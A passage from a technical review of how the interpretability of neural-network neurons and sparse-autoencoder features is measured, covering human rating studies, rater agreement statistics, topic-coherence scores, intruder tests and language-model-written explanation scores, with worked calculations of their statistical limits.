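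The same calculation applies to a finding of no difference. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a blinded study in which five raters judged 405 features from three SAE designs and rated the designs about the same. With 135 features per design and fractions near one half, the standard error of the difference between two designs is about 6 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a 10-point gap.

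Readers also need to know which units were sampled. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters examined 30 randomly chosen features per SAE, excluding "dead" features that never activated in 100,000 inputs. This is reasonable, since a dead feature has no activations to examine. But if raters judge 80% of the live features interpretable and half the dictionary is dead, only 40% of the dictionary is interpretable. This exclusion could favor an architecture that leaves many of its neurons unused.

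### Differences between raters

In the SoLU study, one rater marked about 20% of baseline neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. All three marked about 60% of the SoLU neurons, so the gain was about 40 percentage points for the first rater and 20 for the others. Elhage and colleagues discussed this difference after unblinding the data and concluded that the first rater had set a higher bar and, in particular, had been less willing to ignore weak activations. They hesitated to infer that a stricter definition of interpretability would always give a larger effect.

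Curiously, the stricter rater did not judge the SoLU neurons more harshly. This may be because SoLU shrinks weak activations, leaving a strict rater less to object to. If so, part of the 40-point gain depends on where in the network the raters looked.

Pairing features by rater can remove much of the effect of raters' different standards. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) had raters judge 342 features in random order, answering Yes, Maybe or No. They matched each feature of the new SAE design with a baseline feature from the same model, layer and position within the layer, judged by the same person. With No scored as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, a strict rater who answers No for the baseline and Maybe for the new design contributes the same difference as a lenient one who answers Maybe and Yes. The new design scored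 0.13 higher on average (90% interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06), and they concluded only that its features were at least comparable to the baseline's. A comparison of architectures could pair neurons by rater and depth in the same way.

Even raters with equal standards may disagree about individual neurons. Two people could each approve 60% of a sample and choose largely different neurons. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

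$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each rater approved the same proportion of items but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether the interpretations of 40 SAE features were plausible, without seeing each other's labels or the automated scores. They agreed on 37 features (92.5%). Kappa was 0.826, which implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance.

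Other recent raters have agreed far less. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people made 315 evaluations of a system built on a variational autoencoder, a kind of generative network, scoring qualities such as comprehensibility and faithfulness. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.02. The paper attributes this to evaluators with different expertise using the scale differently, and stresses that scores fell within one point of each other 78% of the time. That is weak evidence of agreement, because two people picking at random among three neighbouring scores, say 3, 4 and 5, would also come within one point 78% of the time. They would match exactly 33% of the time, and the evaluators did so 32% of the time.

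Raters can also agree that a feature is interpretable but disagree about what it means. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked for this in a blinded pilot study of 100 features of a vision model. The study collected scores from four people and two AI models, and measured how similar the raters' written descriptions were.

Some studies avoid relying on raters' personal standards by setting a task with a right answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes one such test for vision models. Participants saw the images that activated a neuron most and least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. For language models, three annotators in *C²R* (2026) each made 450 predictions about when 30 SAE features would activate. Answers to such tasks are right or wrong however strict or lenient the person is, so scores from different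 people are easier to combine.

### Ratings on a scale of 0 to 100

A yes-or-no verdict treats a nearly clean neuron and a hopeless one alike if both miss the bar. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead. Their raters saw the tokens that activated a unit most, the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, and example passages with the activations shaded in blue. They wrote a description of the unit before scoring it. The average scores for units of Pythia-70M, a small open model, were:

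| Selection of units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on inferring a profession from a biography | 36.0 | 81.5 |

These scores can't go in the same column as the SoLU percentages, because a score of 52.8 does not mean that people understood 52.8% of the features. The averages have no error bars. They also depend heavily on which units are selected. The SAE features that mattered most for a task scored up to 29 points higher than random ones, while the neurons' scores hardly changed, so a table comparing the important units of one architecture with random units of another would be worthless.

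Marks and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. They expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. They also noticed that raters tended to describe features by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar ("plural nouns"), so a feature that tracked grammar precisely could get a poor score. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" more broadly than Elhage and colleagues do, to include single coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates have no special status, so the low scores in the middle column are weak evidence about the hidden neurons of a feedforward layer.

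### Features that the LayerNorm brings back

Elhage and colleagues had two reservations about their own result. One concerns the LayerNorm that rescued the loss. The raters looked at activations before this step, but the rest of the model receives them after it. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and two input vectors have the same length. One is concentrated on a single neuron and the other spreads over four:

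| Stage | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| SoLU(x), seen by raters | (3.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| LN(SoLU(x)), used by the model | (2.6, −0.4, −0.4, …) | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) |

At the stage the raters saw, the largest activation in the spread vector is only an eighth of the largest in the concentrated one. The LayerNorm then scales both vectors to the same length, 2.83, so the spread feature can influence the model just as much as the concentrated one. The same reasoning gives an exact identity. Softmax divides every coordinate by the same sum, and LayerNorm ignores any common factor (apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero), so the sum cancels:

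$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\left(\frac{x\,e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

A model that used $x\,e^x$ in place of SoLU would therefore have the same outputs, loss and perplexity. But a rater who looked at the activations before the LayerNorm would see different numbers. SoLU divides by a sum that varies from token to token, which can change which snippets rank among a neuron's strongest 20. In principle, the same network could then get different interpretability ratings depending on which of the two equivalent formulas someone used to write it.

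The LayerNorm could thus let the model keep two kinds of features. Some align with neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and stay small before the LayerNorm, where people inspect them, but the LayerNorm scales them back up. To look for the second kind, Elhage and colleagues compared text that activated neurons at various levels before and after the LayerNorm. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before. His sorting was informal and unblinded, though the effect seemed to them too striking to come from bias.

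They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many neurons they had made no progress on before, particularly in the first layer. That is a fair judgement of its usefulness to researchers, but the gain from 35% to 60% is an incomplete comparison of whole architectures because it leaves out whatever became harder to find. Rating a second sample of neurons after the LayerNorm would have shown how much of the gain remained there.

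### Beyond the strongest activations

The other reservation, added after publication, concerns the rating method itself. A neuron's strongest activations can share a clear theme that its weaker ones don't fit. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that neurons with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them less optimistic, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. They now regard the metric as "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim at monosemantic models. SoLU illustrates the danger because it preserves large activations and suppresses small ones, and the raters judged it by the large ones.

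By 2023, many of the same researchers had turned from new architectures to SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they had trained models in which typically only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They therefore compared the 512 neurons of an ordinary one-layer transformer with the features of an SAE.

They also changed the rating method, dividing the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drawing examples evenly from all of them. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored the intervals without knowing whether each unit was a neuron or an SAE feature. He formed one hypothesis for each unit and gave each interval up to 14 points, based on his confidence in the hypothesis, how well the activating tokens fitted it, how well it matched the output tokens the unit made more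 likely, and how specific it was.

The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for intervals of SAE features. A 0 means that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is so wide that sampling error is hardly a concern, but the scores come from one person and one very small model. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units, and intervals of the same unit are not independent, so an error estimate should use the number of units as its sample size.

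Even a good feature becomes less specific as its activation falls. One SAE feature in the study responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. When the feature was strongly active (above 5), 98% of the tokens were Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Someone who looked only at the top 20 examples would have missed this. Strong activations deserve more weight because they have larger effects on the output, but weaker ones should not be ignored. *Jumping Ahead* also drew examples from the full range of activations for its raters.

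Sampling the whole range still leaves out texts that fit the theme but don't activate the neuron. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to test an explanation is to show people the strongest inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this test measures only recall, here the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the explanation. If a neuron responds to French, the explanation "text in a European language" fits all its strongest inputs and gets a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to German or Spanish.

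They propose measuring the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all inputs, and tested this on vision models. This is difficult because most concepts are rare and raters make mistakes. They measured a 13% error rate on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them but wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990.

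A majority vote among several raters is of limited help because it ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. For a concept present in 1% of inputs and judged by three independent raters, the probability that it is really there is 75% if all three report it. If only two do, the probability is 6%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

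They also choose inputs more efficiently. A random sample would contain almost no lizards, so they use an inexpensive image model to guess where the concept occurs and show raters more of the inputs that affect the correlation most. They then weight the answers to correct for this bias. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720, or from about $600 to $4 for each pair of a neuron and an explanation. At that price, a study with 60 neurons from each of two models would cost $480. Ratings of text would probably cost more, because reading a passage takes longer than looking at an image.

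## Coherence of the inputs that activate a feature

A feature is coherent to the degree that its activating inputs share a recognisable theme. The raters in the SoLU study judged coherence by their own standards, but researchers also measure it in more standardised ways. They count how often the activating words occur together in other text, test whether a judge can spot an example that doesn't belong, or have a language model rate a page of examples from 1 to 5.

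### Co-occurrence scores

Counting words comes from topic modelling. Once Chang and colleagues had found that likelihood and human judgement disagreed about topics, topic modellers wanted an automatic score that followed people more closely. The usual choice became normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

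$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\ln P(w_i, w_j)}$$

In a large reference corpus, $P(w_i)$ is the share of short windows of text, typically ten words long, that contain the word $w_i$, and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both $w_i$ and $w_j$. The score is 1 for two words that only occur together and 0 for two that occur together as often as expected by chance. It approaches −1 for two that never occur together. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its most probable words.

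Suppose the reference corpus has ten million windows, with these (invented) counts:

| Pair | Windows with each word | Windows with both | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tropical, storm | 10,000 and 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.54 |
| tropical, cyclone | 10,000 and 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.60 |
| storm, cyclone | 20,000 and 4,000 | 400 | 8 | 0.39 |
| tropical, bridge | 10,000 and 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |
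| storm, bridge | 20,000 and 10,000 | 40 | 20 | 0.06 |

"Tropical" and "storm" appear together in 0.0002 of all windows, 100 times as often as expected by chance. Their score is ln 100 / −ln 0.0002 = 4.61/8.52, or 0.54. The word pairs in the topic *tropical, storm, cyclone* average 0.51. Replacing "cyclone" with "bridge" lowers the average to 0.20.

A researcher could score a neuron the same way, using the words that activate it most. This would work for a neuron that responds to a subject such as the weather, but not for one that responds to grammar. A neuron for plural nouns might respond to "taxes", "engines" and "cousins", which rarely occur within ten words of each other. Their NPMI would be close to 0 even though the pattern is easy to name. A list of words also leaves out context, which matters for a neuron that responds to "left" only when it means the direction.

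### Where automatic scores and people disagree

Even for topics, NPMI is less reliable than its wide use suggests. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. The evidence that NPMI tracks human judgement came from older models, so nobody knew whether the relationship held for neural ones.

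Hoyle and colleagues tested this with LDA and two neural models, the Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE) and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM). They tried 164 settings for each model, kept the setting with the highest NPMI, and produced 50 topics per model from *New York Times* articles and 50 from Wikipedia. Crowdworkers judged a random 40 of the 150 topics from each corpus, either by finding an intruder among the words or by rating the topic on a three-point scale. At least 15 people judged each topic, because the researchers had calculated that the eight workers per task in the 2009 study were too few.

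By NPMI, D-VAE was clearly the best model and LDA came second. People gave no such clear answer: D-VAE did better on the intruder task, but the ratings favoured LDA. Across topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and human scores was between 0.27 and 0.48 with the larger reference corpora. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

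A correlation of that size can still mislead someone choosing between models. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and tested for a difference in both NPMI and human scores. Of the differences that were significant by NPMI, 31% to 48% did not appear in the human scores, depending on the corpora and the task. For $C_v$, a measure related to NPMI and the best automatic one they tried, this false discovery rate was still 19% in its most favourable setting.

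This is partly because NPMI gives obscure topics high scores. One D-VAE topic of abbreviations from company earnings reports (*inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr* and so on) had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average human rating of only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about city government had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet everyone found the intruder in it. Workers knew the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but in only 70% for D-VAE. Dropping answers from people who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, though NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

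Human raters can also give a coherent feature a low score because they lack context. Only 23% of workers found the intruder in a topic containing *bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen* and *broker*, though the topic makes sense to someone who knows that the newspaper printed property listings. A language-model neuron that responds to a particular document format could fail an intruder test for the same reason.

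Later work has mostly strengthened the case against relying on automatic coherence. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, compared six families of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, with philosophy students as judges. Top2Vec had the highest $C_v$ but the lowest accuracy on word intrusion, 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest $C_v$ and the highest accuracy, 90%. The rank correlation between $C_v$ and accuracy across the six families is −0.6, but with so few families a correlation that large could easily arise by chance.

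They also found that judges did slightly worse when the intruder was similar in meaning to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145), and that the intruders were not equally hard across the six families. Correcting for this did not change the ranking, but it could if the scores were closer, so a comparison of architectures should use equally hard intruders for each one.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) replaced the word list with a task closer to how people use topic models. A person reads documents from one topic, infers a category, and applies that category to other documents. The best language models tested were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. Automatic evaluation can therefore work when the model does the same task as the person and someone has checked that their answers agree.

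### The intruder test on features

Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the intruder test to SAE features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Explanation scores, the more common method, depend on both the feature and how well someone has described it. In the intruder test, a judge only has to recognise a pattern, not describe it.

Each trial presents five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature under test, and the fifth, the intruder, activates a different feature instead. Marks around the activating tokens show the judge where to look, and the intruder has marks around a similar number of random tokens. The judge has to pick the intruder, so a judge who guesses is right 20% of the time.

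In each trial, the four activating passages come from the same decile of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. A feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, which avoids the SoLU study's reliance on the strongest activations.

Paulo and Belrose trained four SAEs on the outputs of feedforward layers 9, 15, 21 and 27 of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. They served as the human judges themselves and tested 56 features, about 14 per layer, with 10 to 20 trials for most. They shuffled the trials so that the same feature rarely appeared twice in a row, and hid the decile. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

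Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, did the same task with at least 50 trials per feature. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. In a smaller check with 40 features, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. But Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely above chance, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores.

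People usually scored higher than the machines. Paulo and Belrose welcome this, since it suggests that language models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. Because of this gap, machine and human scores shouldn't be reported in the same column. A high correlation across the features of one model also doesn't rule out bias between models. A judge could rank features well within each of two architectures but still miss more of the themes typical of one.

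### Features that pass with more than one theme

A feature can score well on the intruder test without having a single theme. Suppose a feature responds equally often to two unrelated things, French text and computer code, and the intruder is about cooking. If all four activating passages are French, the intruder is obvious. If two are French and two are code, it is still the only passage without a partner. Only a split of three to one leaves two odd passages, and the judge then has to guess between them. The four-to-none splits have a probability of 1/8, the three-to-one splits 1/2 and the even split 3/8, so the expected accuracy is

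$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1 = 0.75$$

The same reasoning gives 56% for three equally common themes and 46% for four. These figures assume an ideal judge and an intruder that fits none of the themes. Under those assumptions, a polysemantic feature with two clean themes would score higher than the average feature in the study, so a feature that scores 75% may still be polysemantic.

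Drawing passages from a single decile could hide a second theme. If a feature responded strongly to French and weakly to code, every trial would contain only one of the two. Paulo and Belrose checked for this with a variant in which all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, accuracy should stay near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four passages came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, but only about 13% when the strengths were reversed. They conclude that most of these features are not both monosemantic and simply on or off.

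### Trials and features needed for a reliable score

A judge who guesses will sometimes do well by luck. The chance of at least k correct answers in n trials is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.2^{\,j}\; 0.8^{\,n-j}$$

The table lists the smallest k that a guessing judge would reach less than 5% of the time:

| Trials per feature | Correct answers needed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
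| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 16 | 32% |
| 100 | 28 | 28% |

With ten trials, a feature on which the judge scores 40% is therefore indistinguishable from one with no pattern at all. The number of trials also has to be large enough for a truly coherent feature to pass. For a feature on which the judge's long-run accuracy is p, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

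$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\cdot 0.4 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.2}\right)^2$$

This comes to about 29 trials if p is 40% and about 109 if p is 30%. At 65%, the average in the study, an exact calculation gives seven trials. Ten to twenty trials are enough to recognise a clearly coherent feature but too few to tell a faint pattern from no pattern.

Comparing two architectures requires scoring many features, rather than running many trials on each, because scores vary so much between features. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is plausible if a third are above 80% and a seventh are below 30%. With 56 features from each model, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 5.7 points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could be due to chance. Detecting a gap of five points would take about 290 features from each model, which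 is practical with a machine judge but tedious for a person.

### Coherence ratings by language models

A simpler method is to give a language model a page of activating examples and have it rate their coherence from 1 to 5. Mendoza-Smith (2026) used this method in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* to check a compact kind of SAE. Each direction in an ordinary SAE's dictionary has a learned number for every coordinate of the activation vector. In an Expander SAE, each direction can be nonzero in only d coordinates, which are chosen at random before training and then fixed. This saves storage but could make the features harder to interpret.

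He sampled 25 features from an ordinary SAE and 25 from each of two Expander SAEs, with d set to 200 and 7. All three dictionaries described the same layer of Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 coordinates. He matched the samples on how often the features fired, so that rarer features in one design could not explain a difference in coherence. Each feature had an anonymously labeled page showing the 15 contexts, each 16 tokens long, that activated it most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated every page three times without knowing which design it came from. They also proposed a label of one to three words for the feature, or reported no clear concept.

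| Dictionary | Mean coherence | 95% interval | Features with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 3.59 | 3.21 to 3.96 | 100% |
| Expander, d = 200 | 3.72 | 3.34 to 4.06 | 96% |
| Expander, d = 7 | 2.83 | 2.43 to 3.27 | 84% |

The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.74. Mendoza-Smith correctly describes the ordinary SAE and the larger Expander SAE as statistically indistinguishable, but a 95% interval for their difference runs from about −0.40 to +0.66, so either design could be noticeably better. The drop at d = 7 is more convincing, at about 2.6 standard errors.

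No people rated these pages, so the judges' agreement could partly reflect tendencies that language models share. The three repeated ratings add little, because each judge ran at a temperature of 0, which makes its answers nearly deterministic. The labels were also a lenient test, since every feature of the ordinary SAE got one even though the average coherence was well below 5. The pages included only the strongest activations, so these ratings, like the SoLU ratings, don't cover weaker ones.

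The study compares dictionaries rather than language models, since all three SAEs describe the same Pythia network. A comparison of architectures could use the study's anonymous labels, mixing of features from all the models, two judges and published intervals. But if an architecture's neurons fire rarely by design, matching on firing rate would select its least typical neurons and remove part of the effect under study. A researcher could report both a matched sample and a random one. The comparison would also need several training runs of each language model, whereas these ratings come from one run of each dictionary.

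### Duplicate features and features with little effect

All these measures score features one at a time, so they miss duplication. A layer with a thousand neurons that all respond to the word "the" would have perfect coherence. Topic modellers check for this with diversity, the number of distinct words among all the topics' top words divided by the total number of top words. For example, fifty topics with ten top words each have 500 in total, and if only 330 of those are distinct, diversity is 0.66.

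Prouteau and colleagues added a human version in which judges see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec did best on this task after doing worst on word intrusion, so its topics were easier to tell apart even though people found them less coherent. Agreement between judges was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.69 for word intrusion. The same task would work with passages that activate one feature or two.

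A more serious limit is that a coherent feature may not affect the model's output. For example, a neuron could respond only to French text but have outgoing weights that are all zero. It would get the highest score on every test of coherence, yet ablating it would change nothing. Adding such neurons could raise an architecture's average coherence without making the computation that produces its predictions any easier to understand.

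There is little direct evidence on whether influential features are more or less coherent than others. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) took an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B and estimated from gradients how much each feature affects the output. They then had a language model rate the coherence of the 20 most influential features and 20 controls. The influential features scored 0.15 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5.

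This is very weak evidence. Sarkar and Deka give no error bars for the gap, and their only rater was a 7-billion-parameter model whose ratings they did not check against people's. If ratings vary as much between features as they did in the Expander study, where the standard deviation was about 0.95, the standard error of the gap is 0.30. The data would then be compatible with a true gap anywhere from −0.74 to +0.44, and detecting a true gap of 0.15 would take about 320 features in each group. Sarkar and Deka suggest that influential features are coherent individually but varied when pooled, but that would not explain a lower average, because the model rated each feature separately.

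By contrast, human raters in the study by Marks and colleagues gave higher scores to SAE features that had large effects on a task than to random ones. The two results could both be right, because those features mattered for one narrow task, while Sarkar and Deka measured influence on general text.

One remedy is to weight each feature's coherence by the effect of ablating it. Suppose three features have coherence ratings of 5, 4 and 2, and ablating them one at a time raises the loss by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.15 nats. The plain average is 3.67, but the weighted average is

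$$\frac{5(0.01) + 4(0.04) + 2(0.15)}{0.01 + 0.04 + 0.15} = 2.55$$

The weighted figure is lower because the feature that affects the predictions most is the hardest to understand. The weights are only approximate when features can substitute for one another, because removing one of two duplicate features might barely change the loss.

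## Explanations written and tested by a language model

A feature's examples can look coherent to a judge even if the apparent pattern fails on other text. An explanation score tests for this. One language model describes the pattern in words, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature will activate in new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). OpenAI also released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, one of its older models.

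### Simulating a neuron

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on a large body of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and collect passages that activate it.
2. Show some of these passages, with the activations, to a second model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the explanation without the activations to a simulator, a model that predicts the neuron's activation on each token of passages the explainer did not see.
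4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. According to a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, each line of the explainer's prompt contained one token, a tab and the token's activation. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token t and $s_t$ the simulated one, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

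where the bars mark averages. Take the held-out sentence "Two pounds of flour weigh 907 grams" and two candidate explanations of the same neuron. The activations below are invented and run from 0 to 10:

| Token | Real | Simulated from "units of weight" | Simulated from "numbers and measurements" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| pounds | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| of | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| flour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
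| weigh | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 907 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| grams | 9 | 10 | 7 |

For "units of weight", the numerator is 107 and the two sums multiplied under the square root are 92 and 138, so the score is 107/112.7, or 0.95. The vaguer explanation scores 35/87.9, or 0.40, because it makes the simulator predict activity on "Two" and "907". Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that halved all its predictions would get the same score.

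AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), a republished version of OpenAI's text, reports that the vast majority of explanations for GPT-2's neurons scored poorly and that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores rose when OpenAI used a more capable explainer, had GPT-4 think up counterexamples and revise its explanations, or trained models with different activation functions. Only the last of these changes the architecture, so an architecture comparison has to use the same explainer and the same number of revisions throughout. Otherwise, a better explanation could be mistaken for a better architecture.

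*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations against a stricter standard, that a neuron should activate on every string that refers to the concept named in its explanation and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons also gave little evidence that they carried the concept to the rest of the model.

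### Yes-or-no tests

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with simpler questions. The SAE features they studied are inactive on nearly all tokens, so they reasoned that predicting whether a feature is active matters more than predicting how strongly it activates.

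In their detection test, a judge model reads the explanation and five passages, then reports which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge reports whether those tokens fit the explanation. For detection, the judge decides only whether the sentence about flour as a whole fits "units of weight". For fuzzing, the marked tokens might be "pounds" and "grams", which fit that explanation, or "flour", which doesn't.

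Their cost estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each are as follows:

| Test | Llama 70B as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The form of simulation that takes less compute needs the simulator's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt. The providers of leading closed models did not supply these probabilities.

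To check the tests against human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted the passages that activated the features. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 features, the differences between the three could be due to chance, but fuzzing and detection did at least about as well as simulation, which takes more compute.

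Fuzzing mostly doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the context in which a feature activates. One feature's explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could match a marked "is" to the description, but could not predict which sentences containing "is" would activate the feature. Detection doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the active token's position, and neither test measures how well it predicts the strength of the activation. The explanation of a feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator could not predict which part of an address would activate the feature.

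None of these tests measures what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description covered the text that activated it, and its detection score was 0.6. They therefore also tested whether an explanation helps predict the text a model generates while someone manipulates the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. An architecture with many features of this kind could have a poor average fuzzing score and still be understandable.

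Some studies turn the score into a pass or fail. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) have a judge model describe a feature from the contexts where it activates most strongly, then predict which held-out tokens will activate it. The feature counts as interpretable if at least 50% of the predictions are right. The percentage of features that pass is easy to read, but a feature at 49% fails just like one at 0%. The threshold also means little without the accuracy of guessing, which would be 50% in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples.

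Equal numbers make an explanation look more precise than it is. Suppose a judge using some explanation recognises 90% of the passages that activate a feature and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 90%. If the feature is active in one passage in a thousand, however, the share of accepted passages that really activate it is

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9 + 0.999\times 0.1} = 0.009$$

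or less than 1%. Paulo and colleagues report that most of their features were active in less than 0.1% of the text, so this is a realistic case. Random inactive passages are also too easy to reject. If a feature responds to "bank" only beside a river, the explanation "the word bank" would still do well, because few random passages mention a bank of any kind. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking inactive passages from similar features instead.

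### Scores that change while the model stays the same

Paulo and colleagues found that a weaker judge lowers the scores, even for detection and fuzzing. Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced similar scores on those two tests, but Claude's scores were higher on simulation. The scores also depend on the explainer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, got better explanations by having an AI agent propose competing hypotheses and test them with targeted prompts than by having explanations written in one attempt. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, point out that descriptions in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent. Their structured descriptions were just as accurate but shorter and more consistent.

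The choice of examples can change a feature's score completely. Paulo and colleagues wrote one explanation from the strongest examples and another from examples across the whole range of activations. Two of their features show opposite effects:

| Feature | Source of examples | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" and similar words | strongest | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" and similar words | whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
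| Food and leftovers | strongest | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food and leftovers | whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The strongest examples of the first feature suggested a physical or chemical buffer, but weaker ones included "buffs" and "Buffy". For the second feature, the wider sample hid the theme, and the explainer wrote a vague explanation about prepositions and articles. Sampling the whole range still did better on average. A test that used only the strongest examples would not show this advantage, because narrow explanations do well on those.

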